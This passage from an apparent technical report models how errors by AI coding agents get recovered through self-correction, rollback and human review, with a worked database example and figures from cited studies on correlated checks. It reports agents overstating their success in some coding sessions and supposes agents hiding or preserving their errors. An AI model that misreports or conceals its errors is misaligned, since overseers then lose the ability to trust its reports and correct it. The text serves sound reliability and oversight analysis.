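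Showing people fewer requests may not be enough to keep them alert. Yan also tested standing rules, which let users allow or forbid a type of action in advance. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of out-of-scope actions that users blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved everything individually. Users with standing rules mostly chose to have the assistant ask, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope requests they saw. Feedback looks more promising, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice may explain part of the gain. Predicting which errors an agent will fix itself could also help, since the system could then alert people only to the others.

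Human review is even less independent when people rely on the agent's own account of its work. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants asked the agent to check its code or write the tests, which can repeat the original misunderstanding. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned record of the agent's actions, but those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Agents also overstated their success in 1.8% of the published coding sessions, according to an analysis by the research group Transluce that Baumann and colleagues cite.

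Suppose that a user catches 60% of errors when the agent's summary mentions a problem and 10% when it reports success. If the summary mentions 80% of ordinary errors, the user catches 50% of all ordinary errors. If it never mentions errors that the agent has a reason to hide, the user catches only 10% of those. An analyst who tested the user on ordinary errors and applied the result to hidden ones would give the hidden ones five times as much recovery credit as they should get.

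## A worked recovery estimate for a coding agent

Suppose a company lets a coding agent correct customer records, merge duplicates and delete closed accounts in its production database. An analyst wants to know how likely an error by the agent is to lead to irreversible harm. The agent and most of the numbers are hypothetical, but the calculation shows which numbers are worth measuring.

### States and inputs

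The model follows one error at a time through six states:

- **Normal:** the database holds what it should.
- **Recoverable error:** some records are wrong, but no lasting harm has followed yet.
- **Irreversible harm:** for example, the last copy of some records is gone, or confidential data has gone to the wrong customer.
- **Recovered by the agent:** the agent notices the error and fixes it as it works.
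- **Recovered by rollback:** an automatic check finds the error and restores the earlier records.
- **Recovered by a person:** an employee notices the error and corrects it by hand.

Keeping the three recovered states separate lets the company later compare each recovery probability with its logs. After any recovery, the system returns to normal.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that are irreversible at once | 0.05 | Illustrative |
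| Rate of harm from an open error | 0.5 per hour | Illustrative |
| Recoverable errors the agent can correct | 0.548 | Measured on desktop tasks |
| Rate of self-correction | 6 per hour | Illustrative |
| Recoverable errors rollback can correct | 0.80 | Illustrative |
| Rate of rollback | 2 per hour | Illustrative |
| Recoverable errors a person can correct | 0.39 | Measured on silent coding defects |
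| Rate of correction by a person | 1 per hour | Illustrative |
| Recoverable errors that defeat all three | 0, then 0.15 | Illustrative |

The 0.548 is the share of desktop errors that agents fixed in Duan and colleagues' traces, and the 0.39 comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with a coding agent. Neither value was measured on database work. The rates include the time it takes to notice the error.

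### Self-correction alone

With probability 0.05, the error is irreversible at once. Otherwise self-correction at 6 per hour competes with harm at 0.5 per hour, and harm comes first with probability $0.5/(0.5+6) = 0.077$. If the agent can correct every recoverable error, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.077 = 0.12.$$

Now suppose that the agent can correct only 54.8% of recoverable errors. The other 45.2% stay in the database until they cause harm, so

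$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.05 + 0.95\,\big[0.452 + 0.548 \times 0.077\big] = 0.52.$$

The never-recovered share makes the estimate four times as high, although the agent corrects errors just as quickly as before. It is also the input that matters most:

| Change to the model | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| Halve the share of errors that are irreversible at once | 0.51 |
| Halve the rate of harm | 0.50 |
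| Double the rate of self-correction | 0.50 |
| Halve the share the agent can never correct | 0.32 |

Even instant self-correction would only lower the result to 0.48. The choice of study changes it far more. The result is 0.35 with the 74% that GPT-5.2 achieved on design-to-code work, and 0.86 with the 16% that the best model achieved in Dokme and colleagues' much stricter test.

The calculation also assumes that every unrecovered error eventually causes harm, which is pessimistic if someone regularly checks the data. If a check one hour after each error fixed anything still wrong, the probability of harm would be 0.26. A company that has such a check should include it in the model, with evidence that it works.

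### Adding rollback and a person

First suppose that the three recovery methods are independent, so whether one can correct an error gives no information about the others. For each recoverable error, any combination of the three may work. If self-correction and rollback can both fix it but a person can't, the two rates add up, and harm comes first with probability $0.5/(0.5+6+2) = 0.059$. If none of them can, harm is certain. Averaging over all eight combinations gives these results:

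| Recovery in the model | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Self-correction | 0.52 |
| Self-correction and rollback | 0.24 |
| All three, independent | 0.21 |

For a recoverable error, the chance that all three methods fail to recover in time is 0.16. Multiplying their separate chances of failure gives 0.13, which is too low because all three must finish before the same harm occurs. If it comes within a minute, none of them is likely to be fast enough.

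The 0.80 for rollback is a guess. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The model labeled 35 as failures that restoring the agent's own state would have fixed. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. These runs were mostly question answering, and restoring a database is different from restoring an agent's state. Still, using 35/95 instead of 0.80 would raise the final result from 0.21 to 0.31.

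### A shared blind spot

Suppose the agent deletes every account that a cached customer list shows as closed, but some of those customers reopened their accounts this morning. The agent checks its work against the same list and finds nothing wrong. The automatic check and the employee's dashboard also use that list, so although a good backup exists, nobody knows it is needed.

Let 15% of recoverable errors be of this kind. The overall success shares stay at 0.548, 0.80 and 0.39, because tests of each method alone would already have included these errors. Among the other 85%, the shares are therefore higher: 0.64, 0.94 and 0.46. If the methods are independent within that group, 11% of its errors still lead to harm, and

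$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.05 + 0.95\,\big[0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.11\big] = 0.28.$$

Adding rollback and a person to self-correction lowers the probability of harm by 0.31 if the three methods are independent, but by only 0.24 if they share the blind spot. The blind spot therefore removes about a quarter of the benefit. Even if all three methods instantly fixed every error outside it, the probability of harm would still be 0.19.

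Nuclear analysts face the same problem when one flood both damages a generator and blocks the repair crew. For a software agent, the shared cause is more likely to be information that everyone relies on.

### How often checks fail together

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, measured this effect in a simulation. Small language models proposed changes to databases, schedulers and access controls, and two checks had to approve each change. The researchers varied whether the checks used the same model and the same source of data. These are the shares of 849 unsafe proposals that both checks approved:

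| | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the data source helped much more than changing the model. On the shared source, the second model alone approved 63.6% of unsafe proposals, and requiring the first model's approval as well stopped almost none of these. If the two models had erred independently, both would have approved about 48% of unsafe proposals. The benefit of a second source also depends on the checker. In a separate test with financial questions, the small models were too weak to use the better data, and the benefit disappeared.

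More checks of the same kind soon stop helping, because errors that pass the first few checks tend to get past the later ones too. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) works through a case where half of all answers are wrong and each check catches 70% of the wrong ones on average. After five independent checks, 0.24% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between checks, 4.7% would be wrong, about 20 times as many. These numbers are illustrative, but Han shows that an analyst can estimate the correlation by running a check at least twice on each error in a known set.

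How strongly real systems share errors is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially for accurate models and for models from the same developer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave a reaction's energy per mole when the answer should have been per gram. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how an agent's tests can repeat its misunderstanding of the task, so that wrong code passes them.

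*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 20.6% when they judged coding agents' work, so using different models can add protection. But even a small overlap can be more than chance would produce. Two judges that each err on a random 10% of cases would both be wrong on only about 5% of the cases that either gets wrong.

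### Recovery in published models of agent failure

Published models of agent failure mostly leave recovery out or use assumed rates:

| Model | Treatment of recovery | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, half-life | None, failure is final | Success rates on tasks |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues, three states | One rate for all errors | Illustrative |
| Bouke, competing endings | Safe stopping, but no recovery after harm | Published totals |
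| Or, mean recovery time | Every fault recovers | Simulation with set delays |

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, modelled an agent that fails at a constant rate for each minute a human would need for the task. In this model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The model fit well, which Ord took as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), he has since changed his mind about the constant rate because later fits suggested that the failure rate declines during a task.

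Zhao proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that agents are correcting themselves, even if the failure rate declines over time. Suppose that half of all tasks have a failure rate of 0.1 per hour and half have a rate of 1 per hour. The average rate among surviving runs starts at 0.55 and falls towards 0.1 as runs on the hard tasks fail, even though each task's rate stays constant. Repeating the same tasks helps to distinguish self-correction from differences in task difficulty, but only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao found that accuracy on the same first steps was lower when the task was twice as long.

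The model closest to the worked example is a three-state chain by Wang, Wen and colleagues. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03. A run with an error recovers with probability $r$ or fails permanently with probability 0.05. Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance of surviving 100 steps from 0.11 to 0.64. But the chain has only one error state, so a run can recover from any error. If 45.2% of errors led to a second error state from which the run could not recover, the chance of survival would drop from 0.64 to 0.29.

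Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models runs that end in approved completion, a safe stop or an action outside the agent's limits. With constant rates and no limit on attempts, the probability that a run ends in an action outside the limits is the rate of that ending divided by the total rate, the same formula as $d/(d+r)$. Bouke treats runs that reach their attempt limit as censored. Bouke also audited 102 safety evaluations. Only 26 released any step-by-step records, and 79 did not separate running out of attempts from failing. None recorded everything needed to estimate the model. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) also treats runs that reach its 20-step limit as censored, but it follows only one event and does not include recovery.

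*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) covers rollback, retries and human approval, but only in 200 simulated runs whose delays were mostly set in advance. Human approval took a median of 12 seconds, and the system recovered from every fault. The paper concludes that recovery took up about 8% of the running time, but its own formula gives 48% for a typical recovery of 6.2 seconds and 6.7 seconds of normal work between faults.

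*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that agents work around a failed tool in 1 to 2.5 seconds, but also describes unanticipated combinations of failures in which steps silently disappeared and the agents never recovered. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes survival curves for agents, but labels the curves it shows as a hypothesis.

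*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) offers a more useful method. It groups the steps in agents' traces into states, counts the transitions between them, and tests whether the resulting chain fits. It gives an uncertainty interval for each transition. On seven controlled test systems, the predicted success probabilities were within about 5 percentage points of those in traces held back for testing. The method has not yet been tried on raw traces from coding benchmarks.

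### Evidence for each input

The company needs to define successful recovery before it can replace the illustrative values. For this agent, recovery could mean that every affected record has its correct value, nothing else has changed and nobody has acted on the wrong values.

It then needs the time of each error and each recovery. For errors that nobody fixed, it needs the time of the last check and why observation stopped. The sample must include successful runs as well as failed ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that no response fully removed the error in any of their 95 runs, but they studied only failed runs. An agent that fixes its error is more likely to finish the task, so runs with recoveries would mostly be missing from their sample, and their result can't be used as a recovery rate of zero.

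The tasks should match the deployment in permissions, step limits and kind of data. Restore tests should start from the state a mistake leaves, including any damage to the backups, and run until the records are usable again.

The company also needs a separate estimate for each cause. With the recovery shares for coding agents in *LH-Bench*, the self-correction model gives a harm probability of about 0.25 for errors that produce a structured message and 0.85 for those with ambiguous signs.

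### Drills with planted errors

Real errors may be too rare or too harmful to supply all this evidence. Engineers can instead plant errors in a copy of the system and record what happens, a method called fault injection. Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend it for studying effects on outside systems, because 92 of their 95 runs never touched one.

A drill can also test for a shared blind spot. The engineers plant 100 recoverable errors, try each recovery method on every error, and count the errors that no method fixes. With the example's inputs, they should find about 6 if the methods are independent and about 16 if there is a 15% blind spot. Testing each method on a different set of errors could not distinguish these two cases.

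Planted errors are useful only if they resemble the agent's own. Han argues that checks should be measured on errors the model made, because a check that is good at finding random errors can be poor at finding the model's own. The company could collect the agent's real mistakes from earlier work and use them as the planted errors.

Drills are also weak evidence about kinds of error that nobody planted. Zheng and colleagues tuned a safety system to keep unsafe actions below 5%. When they left one kind of fault out of the tuning and tested the system on it, the rate reached 26% for one omitted kind and 16% for another.

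### How many trials are enough

If a recovery method fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.0099, or just under 1%. With one failure, the same bound would require 473 trials. At one restore test a night, 300 tests take ten months.

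The trials also have to be independent. Zheng and colleagues tested a safeguard that checks every condition inside the same database transaction as the change. It allowed no unsafe change in 216 runs, for which they give an upper bound of 1.4%. The formula gives that bound for 216 independent trials, but the runs were variations on only 12 tasks. If repeating a task added no new information, there would be 12 trials and the bound would be 22%. The appropriate bound is probably between the two, since the runs also varied the faults.

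To estimate a self-correction share of about 0.55 to within 5 percentage points, the company would need a similar number of trials, about 380 independent errors. Duan and colleagues had 1,202, so sampling error is a small part of the uncertainty in their estimate of 0.548. It is much less certain whether that estimate applies to a database agent, and collecting more desktop errors wouldn't settle this.

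### Using data from an older model

When the company replaces the model behind its agent, some of the old evidence remains useful. The time to restore a backup depends mainly on the database, so old restore tests still apply. The share of errors that rollback can fix may change, because the new model may take different actions. The share of errors the agent corrects on its own is the least likely to carry over to the new model.

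Old results can still provide a starting point if the tasks, tools, step limit and definition of recovery are the same. A Bayesian analyst would turn them into a prior distribution but count each old error as only a fraction $a$ of a new one. If the old model corrected $k$ of $n$ errors and the new one has corrected $x$ of $m$, the estimate is

$$\frac{ak + x}{an + m}.$$

Duan and colleagues' data show how much the discount matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 268 of 588 errors, or 45.6%. Suppose that an analyst then saw only 40 errors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, of which it corrected 26:

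| Weight of the old data | Estimate for the new model |
|---|---|
| 588 errors, no discount | 0.47 |
| 29 errors ($a = 0.05$) | 0.57 |
| 5 errors ($a \approx 0.01$) | 0.63 |
| None | 0.65 |

Sonnet 4.5's actual share across all its errors was 65.9%, about 20 percentage points away from the other model's, so the undiscounted prior would have been badly misleading. If changes of that size are typical, the prior should have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which means the old data should count as only about five errors. One pair of models is a weak basis for choosing a discount, but using it is better than assuming that nothing changed.

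Updates could also lower the recovery share. Lonkar proposes testing each finalized update on fresh cases and comparing protected abilities with a fixed reference version. If the company instead compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a loss of up to 2 percentage points each time, ten updates could lower the share by 20 points without failing a test.

The company should discount evidence of the old agent's blind spots less than evidence of its successes. *ProbeAgent* (2026) grouped failures from 22 agent configurations and found specific errors that persisted after the model or the surrounding software changed. If the old agent never recovered from a certain error, the company should assume the new one won't either until a test shows otherwise.

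### When to give no credit

For some causes of error, the defensible recovery probability is zero. This applies when the error can destroy the means of recovery, such as a deletion that also removes the only backup, or when it does harm faster than anyone has ever responded. It also applies when an agent has reason to preserve the error, unless tests with similar incentives show that something catches such errors. If one error in ten has such a cause, the example's nonrecovery estimate rises from 0.28 to $0.9 \times 0.28 + 0.1 \times 1$, or about 0.35.

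A short test can't establish that the true recovery probability is zero. If the company planted ten hidden errors and recovered from none of them, the probability could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Assigning zero credit is also a poor basis for comparing designs, because a system with a promising but untested restore would get the same score as a system with no restore.
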